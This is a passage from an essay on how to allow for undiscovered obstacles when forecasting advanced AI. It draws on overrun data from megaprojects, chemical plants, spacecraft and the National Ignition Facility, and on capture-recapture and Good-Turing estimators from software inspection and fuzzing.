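Flyvbjerg and colleagues go further and argue that the average IT overrun doesn't exist, because a power law with an exponent below 2 has an infinite mean. The evidence for this is weak. The exponent falls below 2 only when they start the tail at a ratio between about 7 and 19, and real overruns are limited because sponsors would cancel a project whose cost kept growing.

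Delays have a thinner tail than cost overruns. The exponent was 3.3 for 962 projects with schedule data. Among projects that took more than twice as long as planned, about 20% would take more than four times as long as planned, half the corresponding figure for cost. This may be because managers spend money to meet deadlines, as NASA did with its satellite software.

All of these figures leave out terminated projects, because organizations rarely record what such a project would have cost. Flyvbjerg and colleagues point out that terminated projects usually had serious problems, so including them would make the record worse. The sample may also make the industry look better than it is, because only 29 of the 367 companies asked for data agreed to provide it, and those 29 were probably better than average at managing projects. The missing failures matter even more for AI goals that nobody may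 ever reach.

### Small samples of software projects

Earlier studies of software described the typical project differently. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study by Todd Little of 106 projects at one company, which on average took twice as long as estimated. The worst took nearly seven times as long. Little found that the ratios of actual to estimated time followed a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms followed a bell curve. A lognormal distribution also has a long tail, but its extreme values become rare faster than those of a power law. Statistical tests favored the power law for the costs in the 2022 study. Both results may be right, since Little measured time rather than cost, and only at one company.

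Magne Jørgensen and Kjetil Moløkken-Østvold compared 42 software projects and found that effort overruns averaged 9% in those with a flexible development process and 29% in those that went through fixed stages in order. Such differences are useful for choosing a reference class, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues could not separate the two kinds of project in their own data. But a sample of 42 can easily miss extreme overruns. If 1.3% of projects exceed ten times their budget, a sample of that size has a 58% chance of containing none of them.

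The same applies to anyone's personal experience. An engineer who has worked on a dozen projects has probably never seen a tenfold overrun and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that such overruns don't happen.

### How a fault spreads through a system

Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that extreme overruns come from connections between the parts of a system. When one part goes wrong, the parts that depend on it may need changes too, and so may the parts that depend on those. They compare this to a forest fire, where the damage from one lightning strike depends on how many trees stand close together.

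They tested the idea in a simulation of an IT project with 300 components, each costing one unit. About half had no effect on any others, 150 affected one to five others, one affected 25 and one affected 75. In each run, the computer picked one component at random and added an overrun of between 0.1 and 280 units, with every size equally likely. It then added the same overrun to every component further down the chain.

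If a 30-unit overrun hits an isolated component, the project costs 330 units instead of 300, a ratio of 1.1. If the same 30-unit overrun hits the component that affects 75 others, all 76 overrun by 30 units and the project costs 2,580, a ratio of 8.6. That figure excludes any further overruns that those 75 components cause.

After 5,000 runs, the ratios in the upper tail roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 2.5, even though the initial overruns did not. This shows that connections can produce a heavy tail, but it is weaker evidence that they produced the heavy tail in the real project data. Flyvbjerg and colleagues chose the highly connected components in advance, although studies of real systems had found similar ones, and they assumed that a fault passes on at full strength. The simulated power law also started at a ratio of about 29, compared with 2 for real projects. The researchers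 acknowledge that they did not test the mechanism directly.

If the mechanism is right, a forecaster who treats undiscovered obstacles as independent will make a long delay look much less likely than it is. Suppose many steps on an AI roadmap rely on one training method, and it stops working for longer tasks. That one problem would delay all of those steps. It may be worth asking which parts of a roadmap the most other parts depend on, because a surprise there would cause the longest delay.

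### Choosing a class for something new

*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls choosing a reference class both an art and a science. A narrow class resembles the new project more closely but contains fewer cases. Flyvbjerg's 2004 guidance accepted as few as ten projects, while the 2020 update treats fewer than 20 as too few. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a comparison in which reference-class forecasting beat two standard methods only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one. Because the choice is so open, people can also pick the class that supports the answer they want.

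Critics such as Love and Jeffrey Pinto raise a more basic objection, that past records can measure known risks but not unknown unknowns, which by definition nobody can model in advance. This seems only partly right. Past projects ran into many problems that nobody had foreseen, and their overrun ratios include the cost of those problems. An uplift therefore covers surprises if the new project meets about as many as the old ones did, and of about the same size. It can't cover a kind of surprise that no project in the class could have had.

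Kahneman and Lovallo observed that decision makers tend to treat their own problems as unique. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) calls this tendency uniqueness bias when planners and managers apply it to their projects. It arises partly because new projects often use non-standard designs and technology, which makes them look more different than they are. According to *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), it is surprisingly easy to get managers to say that their project is unique, and many never think of looking at other projects. Cantarelli and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Flyvbjerg and colleagues, write that managers dismiss contrary evidence because "our project is different", however similar earlier projects were.

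Managers who see their projects as unique also perform significantly worse than others, according to research by Alexander Budzier and Flyvbjerg that both of these papers draw on. The belief may cause the poor results, since people who think they have nothing to learn from other projects won't learn much from them. But managers of projects that really are unusual have good reason to call them unique, and those projects are probably harder. The finding is therefore a reason for suspicion when someone rejects every comparison, but it doesn't show that a good comparison exists for every project. The project management researcher Graham Winch, whom Cantarelli and colleagues quote, thinks megaprojects are relatively unique, though their promoters sometimes make them more so than necessary.

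Drawing on Winch's argument, Cantarelli and colleagues suggest grouping projects by features such as complexity as well as by industry. Nobody had ever built a fusion power plant, so researchers estimating the cost of one similarly recommended a reference class of projects from other fields that were about as novel and complex. An AI forecaster could likewise look for past projects whose builders understood their technology about as well as AI companies understand theirs.

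## How much worse estimates get when the technology is new

Projects that depend on unproven technology resemble AI roadmaps more closely than most roads, buildings and IT systems do, but their estimates are much worse. How much worse depends partly on things a planner can find out early, such as how much of the design is new and how much testing it has had.

The most detailed evidence comes from plants that process chemicals, oil and minerals. In 1978 the US government was hoping to make fuel from coal and shale, but the estimated cost kept rising, so it paid the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to find out why. *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (Merrow, Phillips and Myers, 1981) analyzed confidential data on 44 plants from 34 companies. Most used some technology new to commercial production, and a few were standard designs.

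### Cost estimates for first-of-a-kind plants

Merrow and colleagues divided estimated cost by actual cost, the inverse of the overrun ratio, so a lower number means a larger overrun. For example, 0.5 means that a plant cost twice its estimate. They had 106 estimates for 40 of the plants, made at five stages from early research (class 0) to the end of detailed engineering (class 4).

| Estimate class | Accuracy planners usually expected | Average estimated/actual cost | Standard deviation | Number of estimates |
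|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±40% | 0.49 | 0.23 | 7 |
| 1 | ±30% | 0.62 | 0.23 | 18 |
| 2 | ±20% | 0.78 | 0.15 | 30 |
| 3 | ±10% | 0.83 | 0.12 | 27 |
| 4 | ±5% | 0.93 | 0.08 | 24 |

At every stage, the average estimate was below the range that planners considered normal. The worst estimate was less than a fifth of what the plant eventually cost.

The earliest estimates averaged 0.49 of actual cost, and the average overrun ratio, actual cost divided by estimated cost, was probably more than 2. For example, if two plants' estimates are 0.25 and 0.75 of their actual costs, the average is 0.5, but their overrun ratios are 4 and 1.33, which average 2.67. Merrow and colleagues divided estimated cost by actual cost partly because a few extremely poor estimates would have dominated the results if they had used the overrun ratio.

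Companies often blamed inflation, new regulations or changes in what they wanted the plant to produce. Merrow and colleagues calculated that these causes, together with strikes, bad weather and other outside events, explained only about a quarter of the average shortfall. They removed the effects of all these causes before calculating the ratios in the table. The remaining shortfall included the cost of design requirements that nobody had recognized at the time of the estimate, such as an extra step to clean the product or a more expensive alloy for a high-pressure vessel. The table is therefore a better guide to undiscovered obstacles than overruns on roads or railways, although it still includes the effects of bad estimates for planned work.

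### Predicting the error from the plan

Merrow and colleagues then looked for features of a project that predicted how far its estimate would miss. They fitted this equation:

estimated cost / actual cost = 1.122 − 0.00297*N* − 0.02125*I* − 0.01137*C* + 0.00111*E* − *kD*

*N* is the percentage of the estimated cost that is for technology unproven in commercial use. *I* is a rating from 0 to 5 of how much trouble engineers had during development with impurities building up in the process. *C* is the number of linked steps in the plant. *E* is the percentage of three minor items, such as land and initial supplies, that the estimate includes, and probably indicates how detailed the estimate is overall. *D* rates how well the company has defined the project, from 2 (engineering complete and the site well understood) to 8 (no engineering and no site). The multiplier *k* is 0.0401 if someone has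 already demonstrated the process at or near commercial scale, and 0.0636 if the process is still in research and development.

Suppose a company estimates that a new plant will cost $100 million. The process is still in development, and the company has done little engineering.

| Factor | Value for this plant | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 1.122 |
| New technology (*N*) | 40% | −0.119 |
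| Impurity problems (*I*) | 3 | −0.064 |
| Linked steps (*C*) | 6 | −0.068 |
| Items included (*E*) | 33% | +0.037 |
| Project definition (*D*) | 6 | −0.382 |
| Predicted ratio | | 0.53 |

The predicted cost is $100 million divided by 0.53, or about $190 million. If the plant had the same number of steps and an equally rough plan, but used proven technology and had no impurity problems, the ratio would be 0.85 and the predicted cost would be about $118 million.

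If the company finishes developing the process and improves the project definition from 6 to 3, the predicted ratio for its next estimate rises to 0.79. For a plant that will really cost $190 million, that estimate would be about $150 million. The estimate rises because the engineers have discovered more of what the plant needs, not because the plant has become more expensive.

The equation explains 83% of the variation in the ratio, and its typical error is 0.083. For the example plant, that error gives a ratio between about 0.44 and 0.61, or a final cost between $164 million and $225 million.

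This accuracy is impressive for such an early prediction, but it probably overstates how well the equation would do on new plants. Merrow and colleagues tried many variables and kept the ones that worked best on the same 106 estimates. Several estimates often came from one plant, so the sample is effectively smaller than 106. The companies also rated impurity problems after the plants were built, and people who knew a project had been expensive may have remembered its development as more difficult. Merrow and colleagues advised companies to fit a similar equation to their own past projects instead of relying on these exact numbers.

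### Plants that ran below capacity

Some problems appeared only after construction. Companies normally assumed that a new plant would produce 85 to 95% of its design capacity. Of the 43 plants with production records, 22 failed to reach 85% in months 7 to 12 after start-up, when they should have been past their initial troubles, and nearly a quarter produced no more than half of their design capacity. The nine plants with no new steps averaged 94% of capacity, while the others averaged 66%.

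A plant's output depended more on the number of new steps than on their share of the cost. Each new step lowered output by about 10 percentage points of capacity, after adjusting for three other factors. Merrow and colleagues explain that the steps in a process plant are linked, so the failure of any major unit, however cheap, can shut the whole plant. The total number of steps made no difference once they had accounted for the new ones, which suggests that proven steps rarely caused serious trouble.

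Engineers also need to know what flows between the steps. To size each piece of equipment, they use equations for the heat and material entering and leaving it, which they can take from earlier plants or calculate from theory. A plant whose equations all came from theory produced about 33 percentage points less than a similar plant whose equations all came from earlier plants. Merrow and colleagues suspected that this gap depended on where the new steps came in the process. If only the last of ten steps is new, earlier plants provide nearly all the data, but if the first step is new, engineers have to guess what will reach the other nine.

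Many proposed AI systems also work in stages, each using the output of the one before. An automated research program, for example, might choose a question, design an experiment, run it and interpret the results. If the program chooses questions in a new way, past experience with the later stages may be less useful, because those stages will receive a different kind of input.

### Technology readiness and spacecraft delays

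RAND's equation predicts cost, but most questions about AI roadmaps are about time. Spacecraft projects provide some evidence on delays. NASA and other agencies rate technologies on a readiness scale from 1 to 9. At level 4, a component has worked in a laboratory. At level 6, a prototype has worked in conditions like those it will face in use. At level 8, the finished system has passed its tests, and at level 9 it has succeeded on a real mission.

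*Stochastic Modeling of Responsiveness, Schedule Risk and Obsolescence of Space Systems* (Dubos, 2011) compared the planned and actual durations of 28 NASA programs. Each program had an average readiness level, weighted by component cost and rounded down to a whole number.

| Readiness level at start | Average delay | Average delay on fitted curve | Largest delay on fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
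| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% |

A program planned for five years would take almost nine with the average delay for readiness level 4, and about five years and four months with the average for level 8. The curve for the average delay is 8.29*e*^(−0.56*R*), where *R* is the readiness level, so each higher level cuts the expected delay by about 43%.

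The range of delays also narrows as technology matures, but only because the longest delays get shorter. At every readiness level, including 4, at least one program finished almost exactly on time. Dubos suspects that the punctual programs with immature technology had built generous margins into their original schedules, though the data could not confirm this. Low readiness is therefore a good reason to expect delays on average, but it doesn't reliably predict how late a single program will be.

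With only about six programs at each level, one unusual mission could change an average considerably. The curve fits the five averages closely, with an R² of 94%, but that does not mean readiness explains 94% of the differences between individual programs. Dubos mentions complexity, funding delays, changing requirements and the manager's experience as other possible causes.

### When the slowest part sets the date

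A single readiness level for a whole spacecraft also doesn't show how many of its parts are immature. A spacecraft can't launch until its last instrument is ready. Dubos and Saleh model this in *Spacecraft Technology Portfolio* by assuming that teams start work on all the instruments at about the same time, so the instrument phase lasts as long as the slowest instrument takes.

Suppose an immature instrument is equally likely to take 24, 36 or 60 months. The average wait for a spacecraft with one such instrument is 40 months. With two, the chance that at least one takes 60 months is 5/9, and the average wait rises to 48 months. With five, that chance is 87%, and the average wait is 57 months. The wait grows because each added instrument is another one that might take 60 months, even though none is harder to build than before. Adding mature instruments that reliably take 24 months would not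 lengthen the wait.

This calculation assumes that the instruments' delays are independent. If a shared cause made all five early or late together, the average wait would stay at 40 months.

Dubos and Saleh give the example of an American missile-warning satellite program, the Space-Based Infrared System. The original plan included the program's first infrared sensor but not the electromagnetic interference it produced, which threatened the satellite carrying it. Engineers made 39 unplanned design changes to reduce the interference, which delayed the sensor by 10 months and put the remaining schedule at risk.

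Once the instruments are ready, engineers have to assemble and test the spacecraft, and more instruments make this stage longer even if they are mature. Across 21 NASA spacecraft, it took about 4.8 months plus 4.5 months for each instrument, or roughly 9 months for one instrument and 32 months for six.

The same reasoning applies to an AI goal that requires several advances. Suppose a forecaster thinks long-term memory, reliable planning and learning on the job will each probably take about three years, and that different teams can work on them in parallel. The expected time to achieve all three is more than three years, even if each estimate is right.

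### Mature and immature technology in government programs

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has found similar differences among weapons programs. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions*, a 2006 review of 52 programs, reports that research and development costs grew by an average of 34.9% in programs that began with immature technologies and 4.8% in those that began with mature ones. A year later, GAO reported cost increases of 32.3% and 2.6%. Only 16% of the systems in the later review had fully mature technologies when development started, so the 2.6% figure comes from a small group. Many of the same programs probably appear in both reviews, so the second confirms the first less than it seems to.

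Programs with mature technology may also be easier in other ways. For example, fitting a new engine to an existing aircraft involves less new technology than designing an aircraft from scratch, and it is also a smaller job. So the figures don't show how much an agency would save by waiting for the technology to mature before starting the same program.

Weapons programs still start with immature technologies. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that 18 of the 40 programs that joined a fast-track scheme between 2018 and 2025 did so. Programs in the scheme are meant to finish within five years, but nine that entered with several immature technologies made limited progress in maturing them.

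NASA usually does more of the technology development before it commits to a date. It sets a major project's official cost and schedule after the preliminary design review, by which point the project is supposed to have finished developing its technology. GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024) reports that nine of the 11 projects with critical technologies had reached technology readiness level 6 by that review.

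Projects still run late after NASA sets their dates. GAO's *NASA* (2026) reports a combined 14 years of delays and nearly $4.7 billion in cost overruns across the 18 major projects in development. The Orion crew capsule accounts for almost three quarters of the overruns. Because NASA sets its dates late in the design process, these figures leave out most of the time it spent getting new technology to work.

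The size of a delay also depends on which estimate it is measured against. Over the last year, only two of the 18 projects slipped, by a month each. One was the Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, an experimental quiet supersonic aircraft. It first flew in October 2025, one month later than the previous year's estimate but more than three and a half years later than the original date.

### Research and development on its own

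Process plants and spacecraft are still built from a design, but some older studies looked more directly at development work. In a 1959 RAND paper, Andrew Marshall and William Meckling compared early estimates for American weapons with later ones. They concluded that costs commonly rose by 200 to 300% (an overrun ratio of 3 to 4) and that development commonly took a third to a half longer than planned. The errors were larger for weapons that needed a bigger technical advance.

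In a study published in 1971, the economist Edwin Mansfield and his colleagues examined development projects at two American drug companies. The projects cost roughly twice as much as expected on average, and they took about one and a half to three times as long.

Schedules overran by less than budgets for the weapons and NASA's satellite software, but not consistently for the drugs, possibly because a drug company can't shorten a clinical trial that needs two years of observation by spending more money. An AI company with plenty of computing power would face the same limit with any experiment that has to run for a fixed time.

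### Ten years late at the National Ignition Facility

The National Ignition Facility, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, combined a construction project with an open scientific problem. Its 192 laser beams heat the inside of a small metal cylinder, filling it with X-rays. The X-rays compress a capsule of hydrogen fuel at the center until its atoms fuse. The goal was ignition, which in practice meant getting more energy from the fusion than the lasers delivered to the target.

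The laser was more than five years late when the laboratory completed it in 2009, which is a large overrun but a fairly familiar kind. The laboratory then planned to achieve ignition by the end of September 2012. Its computer simulations had indicated that the design would work, but the experiments released far less energy than predicted, and the laboratory missed the deadline.

Over the following years, physicists identified several reasons. The capsules did not collapse evenly. Small irregularities grew during the compression and mixed capsule material into the fuel, which cooled it. Some of the laser light scattered off the hot gas inside the cylinder instead of heating the walls. All of these effects were known gaps that physicists had worried about before 2009, but their size was a surprise.

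Other problems were closer to undiscovered obstacles. The extremely thin plastic membrane that held the capsule in place disturbed the collapse much more than designers had expected. The narrow tube that carried fuel into the capsule also caused trouble. A forecaster listing the difficulties of nuclear fusion would probably not have thought of such minor parts.

The laboratory changed the capsule material, the shape of the cylinder and the timing of the laser pulse. In August 2021, an experiment released about 1.3 megajoules, by far the most until then, but attempts to repeat it released much less. The laboratory finally achieved ignition on December 5, 2022, when the lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fusion released 3.15. Its fusion yield reached 3.88 megajoules in July 2023 and 8.6 in April 2025. The lasers still draw around 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so a power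 plant would need many further advances.

Ignition took almost 14 years from the completion of the laser instead of three and a half, an overrun ratio of about 4. That is well above the average delay for even the least mature spacecraft in Dubos's sample. It is only one case, and people remember it partly because the delay was so long. But it shows that forecasters can badly misjudge the remaining research even when they have a working machine and detailed simulations. Progress was also uneven. The results in 2013 gave little reason to expect ignition within a decade, but it happened in that time.

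### Setting an allowance from novelty

Nobody had ever achieved ignition in a laboratory, so a planner could have known from the start that any date for it was unreliable, though not that a plastic membrane would be one of the problems. In general, the novelty of a technology seems to give planners some idea of how much trouble to expect, but very little idea of what the trouble will be. They can still set an allowance, because that requires only an estimate of the amount.

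A forecaster can look for similar warning signs in an AI roadmap, such as how many steps rely on methods nobody has used at the required scale and how early those steps come. The vagueness of the plan matters at least as much. In the equation that Merrow and colleagues fitted, going from no new technology to all new technology lowers the ratio by 0.30. For a process still in development, going from the best-defined project to the worst lowers it by 0.38. A forecaster should therefore make a larger allowance for a company that announces a date without saying how it will get there than for one with a detailed plan for the same goal.

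With the average delay for spacecraft that started at level 4, a 24-month plan would take roughly 43 months. With the average for level 8, it would take about 26. Ordinary construction and IT projects had an even chance of finishing such a plan within 24 to 29 months. This compares averages with medians, but the gap at level 4 is large enough that choosing between these reference classes could matter more than refining the estimate within any one of them.

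Many AI goals are less mature than anything in the spacecraft data. Level 4 requires a component that works in the laboratory, and some of the components needed for a goal such as fully automated research may not exist yet. No program in the sample started at level 2, so the fitted curve provides no real evidence about delays from that level. Extending the curve that far gives an average delay of 270%, which would turn 24 months into more than seven years. Like the IT data, the records of plants and spacecraft consist mainly of finished projects.

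Double counting is a risk here too. Merrow and colleagues warned that some companies had already begun adding money to their estimates because of RAND's findings. An AI forecaster who finds a roadmap full of untested methods should check whether its author has already moved the date back to allow for them.

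## Statistical methods for counting undiscovered problems

Before anyone reviews a plan, planners can make a rough estimate of how many surprises to expect from how new the technology is. Once several people have reviewed it, their findings provide more evidence. If two reviewers work separately and list almost the same problems, they have probably found most of them, but if their lists hardly overlap, they have probably missed many. Biologists developed formulas based on this reasoning to estimate how many animals live in an area, and software engineers later used them to estimate how many faults remain in a document or program.

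### Comparing two lists

The simplest method is capture-recapture. A biologist catches some animals, marks them and lets them go, then catches a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the biologist has probably marked about half of the whole population.

Suppose reviewer A lists 12 problems with a plan, reviewer B lists 10, and 6 problems appear on both lists. B found 6 of A's 12 problems, or half. If B also found half of all the problems, there are 20 in total. In general,

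estimated total = (length of list A × length of list B) / number in common

which here is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The reviewers found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different problems between them, so an estimated 4 remain.

This estimate depends heavily on the overlap. If the lists shared 5 problems, the estimated total would be 24, with 7 still to find. If they shared 7, the total would be about 17, with 2 still to find. The formula also assumes that the reviewers work independently and that all problems are equally easy to find.

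A single group of testers can use the same arithmetic if someone first plants faults in the program. If the testers find 15 of 20 planted faults, they have presumably found about three quarters of the real ones. Harlan Mills proposed this in 1972, as Briand, El-Emam and colleagues recount in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2001). Later researchers objected that planted faults are much easier to find than real ones.

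### Tests on documents with known defects

Stephen Eick and colleagues first applied capture-recapture to software inspections, in which several people read a document separately and list its defects. They didn't know how many defects their documents contained, so they asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible. The inspectors thought so, but this is weak evidence, because people who miss a defect don't know they missed it.

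Briand and colleagues had a better test. At least six software professionals at NASA had read each of eight documents, which had 15 to 29 known defects each. The researchers formed every possible group of two or more readers and compared each group's estimate with the known total.

Pairs produced poor estimates. The median estimate of the total was 45% too low with the formula closest to the one above, and 36% and 52% too low with two others. A fourth formula was more accurate on average, but its estimates varied widely.

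The error is even larger in the estimate of how many defects remain. For a document with 20 defects, the estimated total would be 11. If the two readers had found 9, they would conclude that 2 were left, when there were actually 11 left.

With fewer than four readers, none of the formulas met the researchers' standard of a typical error within 20% and no extreme outliers. With four or more, the best results came from formulas that allow some defects to be harder to find than others. Briand and colleagues recommended one called the jackknife. In its simplest form, it adds most of the number of defects that only one reader found to the total found so far. *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (Petersson and colleagues, 2004), a review of this literature, reports that most evaluations made the same recommendation, but that the field needed more experience using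 the method in practice.

Briand and colleagues tried scaling up the estimates from pairs, which were usually too low, and found that it didn't work. If past estimates were typically 45% too low, the correction is to multiply new ones by about 1.8. That fixes an estimate that is 45% too low, but it makes an accurate one about 80% too high. The researchers couldn't predict which documents needed the correction.

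The direction of the error also changes as people find more of the defects. *Evaluation of capture recapture models for estimating the abundance* reports that estimates for student projects were too low after one inspection and too high after two. Briand and colleagues cite an experiment on computer code in which the estimates were too high because the readers had already found nearly all the defects. Readers of an AI roadmap have probably found a smaller share of the obstacles, so underestimates seem the greater danger.

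People may do about as well without a formula. *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich, 1999) examined inspectors' own guesses of the share of defects they had found. According to Briand and colleagues, the median error was zero, so the guesses were too high about as often as too low, though individual guesses could still be wrong. Inspectors also see many documents of the same kind, whereas nobody has practised listing the hurdles to advanced AI and later learning how many they missed.

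### Problems that have turned up only once

Other methods use many observations instead of two lists, and count how often each problem has turned up. If people keep running into the same few problems, there are probably not many others. If most problems have turned up only once, there are probably many more still undiscovered.

The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of codebreaking in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next observation will be something new. It is the number of items seen exactly once divided by the total number of observations. In the example of the two reviewers, the lists had 22 entries in total, and 10 problems appeared only once, so the chance that another entry would be a new problem is roughly 10/22, or 45%.

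*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies Good-Turing estimation to fuzzing, in which one program tests another by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. It compares each input to an insect sampled in a rainforest, and each path an input can take through the tested program to a species. In the first 12 hours of a week-long test of image-handling software, one fuzzer tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, including 447 that only one input had taken. The Good-Turing estimate was therefore 447 / 63,600,000, or about one new path for every 142,000 inputs.

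The Good-Turing estimate was much steadier than the time since the last discovery, which could change by a factor of 10,000 within minutes. At the 24-hour mark, the fuzzer had found its latest path only 31 seconds earlier, but the estimated wait for the next one was about 15 minutes. Someone following AI research could similarly read too much into one recent surprise or a few quiet months.

To estimate how many items are missing altogether, Böhme used a formula called Chao1, after the statistician Anne Chao:

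estimated total = items found + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × (items seen once)² / (2 × items seen twice)

where *n* is the number of observations. With millions of inputs, (*n* − 1)/*n* is practically 1. After 12 hours exactly two inputs had taken 70 of the paths, so the estimated total was 4,944 + 447² / (2 × 70), or about 6,370. The fuzzer had found about 78% of them.

Chao meant the formula as a lower bound, as Chao and Colwell (2017) explain in *Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality*. Suppose the chance that the next input finds a new path is one in a million. There might be one undiscovered path with that chance, or a thousand with a chance of one in a billion each. The data can't distinguish these cases, so no formula can give a reliable upper limit.

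In Böhme's example, the same calculation after 24 hours gave an estimate of about 107 paths still to find, but the fuzzer found around 300 more by the end of the week.

### When discovery seems to have stopped

Böhme tested the method on six programs, with ten runs for each, and treated the method's own estimate after 100 hours as the true total. By this generous standard, the estimates for four programs were within 10% of the total after 12 hours, and the other two took 48 hours. When Böhme let the fuzzer continue on one of the programs, it went from about 7,700 paths at 100 hours to 10,800 at 800 hours.

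The estimates were least accurate in the first 12 hours, when the fuzzer was finding many new paths. They could also be badly wrong when one discovery led to many others. Some programs reject almost every input until the fuzzer happens to produce a particular value, which lets it reach a large amount of new code. Before that happens, discoveries tail off and the search looks nearly finished.

*Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) tested seven formulas on more programs, counting blocks of code instead of paths. For a small image converter, all seven gave the same estimate after one day: the fuzzer could reach 486 blocks, and it had already reached them all. By the end of the week it had reached 506. For ffmpeg, a much larger video-processing program, the highest estimate after one day was about 17,200 blocks, but the fuzzer had reached about 22,600 by the end of the week.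 By then, the seven estimates ranged from 22,700 to 75,400.

On five tiny programs with known totals, the estimates eventually became accurate. In simulations based on the larger programs, the best formulas came within 3% of the total when the fuzzer had done 1% to 10% of the testing needed to reach everything. If a complete search takes 30 days, the estimate might be good by day 3. But nobody running a real search knows how long a complete one would take, so they can't tell when to start trusting the estimate.

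Software companies also use reliability growth models, which fit a curve to the number of faults found over time and extend it to where it levels off. In a common version, the rate of discovery is proportional to the number of faults left. Suppose testers find 40 faults in one month and 20 in the next. If the monthly count keeps halving, the total will be 80, with 20 still to find. If they had found 30 in the second month, the same reasoning would give a total of 160, with 90 still to find. The basic models also assume that testers keep working at the same rate and that repairs don't introduce new faults, which the record of undiscovered rework makes doubtful.

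Stringfellow, Andrews and colleagues, in *Estimating the number of components with defects post-release*, found that capture-recapture and curve-fitting both worked quite well in a case study. They were estimating how many parts of a finished product would turn out to have defects, and those parts could at least be listed in advance. For fuzzing, a curve that fits past data better doesn't seem to predict the total better. Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026), in *Better Distributional Fit Does Not Improve Reachable Coverage Estimation in Fuzzing*, tried six types of curve on seven programs, and the best-fitting one gave estimates no more accurate than those from the older formulas.

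### Two invented lists of AI hurdles

The invented lists below show what two forecasters might write if asked separately what stands between present AI systems and fully automated research. Entries in the same row describe the same obstacle in different words.

| Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|
| Long-term memory | Remembering earlier projects |
| Learning on the job | Learning from experience |
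| Noticing its own mistakes | Checking its own work |
| Choosing good research questions | Research taste |
| Planning over several months | |
| Reporting failures honestly | |
| Operating laboratory equipment | |
| Enough electricity | |
| | Training data for long tasks |
| | Coordinating many agents |

Forecaster A lists 8 hurdles and forecaster B lists 6, with 4 in common, so the estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4 = 12. Together they have named 10, which leaves an estimated 2 undiscovered.

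But the estimate depends on which entries are judged to match. A strict reader might treat noticing mistakes and checking work as different hurdles, which leaves 3 matches and gives an estimated total of 16, with 5 still to find. A more relaxed reader might accept all four matches and add a fifth, reasoning that AI systems plan badly over several months because they lack training data for long tasks. The estimated total is then 9.6, with less than one still to find. Briand and colleagues also had to merge different descriptions of the same defect by hand, but their defects were specific errors in a document. AI hurdles are much vaguer, and reasonable people could disagree about most of the rows in this table.

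Forecasters also read the same papers. Suppose there are 30 hurdles, 10 of them widely discussed, and each of two forecasters has an 80% chance of naming each widely discussed hurdle and a 5% chance of naming each of the others. On average, each list has 9 hurdles, the lists share about 6.5, and the formula gives a total of about 12.6. The forecasters have named about 11.5 hurdles between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about one, when they had missed more than 18.

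If the experts specialize, the estimate can instead be too high. A chip designer and a neuroscientist might list almost none of the same hurdles, even if few were left to find.

More lists would help. With the same chances, six forecasters instead of two would name about 15 hurdles on average. Putting the average numbers of hurdles named once and twice into Chao's formula, with *n* = 6, gives a total of about 27, close to the true 30. Any one set of six lists could give a very different answer, though, because the formula divides by the number of hurdles that appear on exactly two lists, which would average less than one.

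Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose a check that doesn't require knowing the true total. They plan to regroup the same observations, for example into 60-minute blocks instead of 15-minute ones, and see whether the estimate stays about the same, as it should. Someone with lists from twelve experts could similarly combine them into six pairs and estimate again. A large change would be a reason to distrust the estimate, but a stable estimate could still be wrong.

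The calculation with six forecasters works only because each had at least a 5% chance of naming even the obscure hurdles. If a problem will appear only when AI systems first run projects lasting several months, today's experts have almost no chance of naming it, however many we ask. The fuzzer had the same difficulty with code behind a check it hadn't passed. A forecaster should therefore treat the estimate as a minimum for the hurdles that people could in principle name now, and allow separately for those that later work will expose.

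Even a correct count would leave out how long each hurdle takes to clear. Two missing hurdles could add a month or ten years. It would be risky to assume that they are about as large as the listed ones. Experts may be more likely to think of large hurdles, but they may also overlook a large one because nobody has yet tried the work that would reveal it.

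## How AI forecasts allow for undiscovered obstacles

Anyone who forecasts a date for advanced AI needs to allow months or years for undiscovered obstacles, even if nobody can count them. The team behind AI 2027, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over coding at a leading AI company in 2027, published its allowance. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) lists the gaps between a difficult benchmark and the capability being forecast, estimates the size of each, and includes a final row for unknown unknowns. Eli Lifland, Nikola Jurkovic and the forecasting company FutureSearch each gave their own estimates.

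The goal is a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, 30 times as fast. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of the system for every human research engineer it has, using 5% of its computing power.

### From a benchmark to a superhuman coder

The forecast starts with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that human experts have attempted for up to eight hours. The forecasters defined saturation as an AI system averaging 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could score in eight hours. The best system in early 2025 scored about 0.6. A curve fitted to past scores reached 1.5 in 2026, but the forecasters used their own judgment for their final estimates of the saturation date. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% range from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic gave one from August 2025 to November 2026.

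An AI system that does well on RE-Bench might still fail at an engineer's job, because the benchmark's tasks are short, have clear scores and involve little existing code. The forecasters therefore defined a series of harder milestones, each adding one difficulty to the ones before. They measured the gaps between milestones in months of AI progress at the 2024 pace. The table gives medians, with 80% ranges in brackets.

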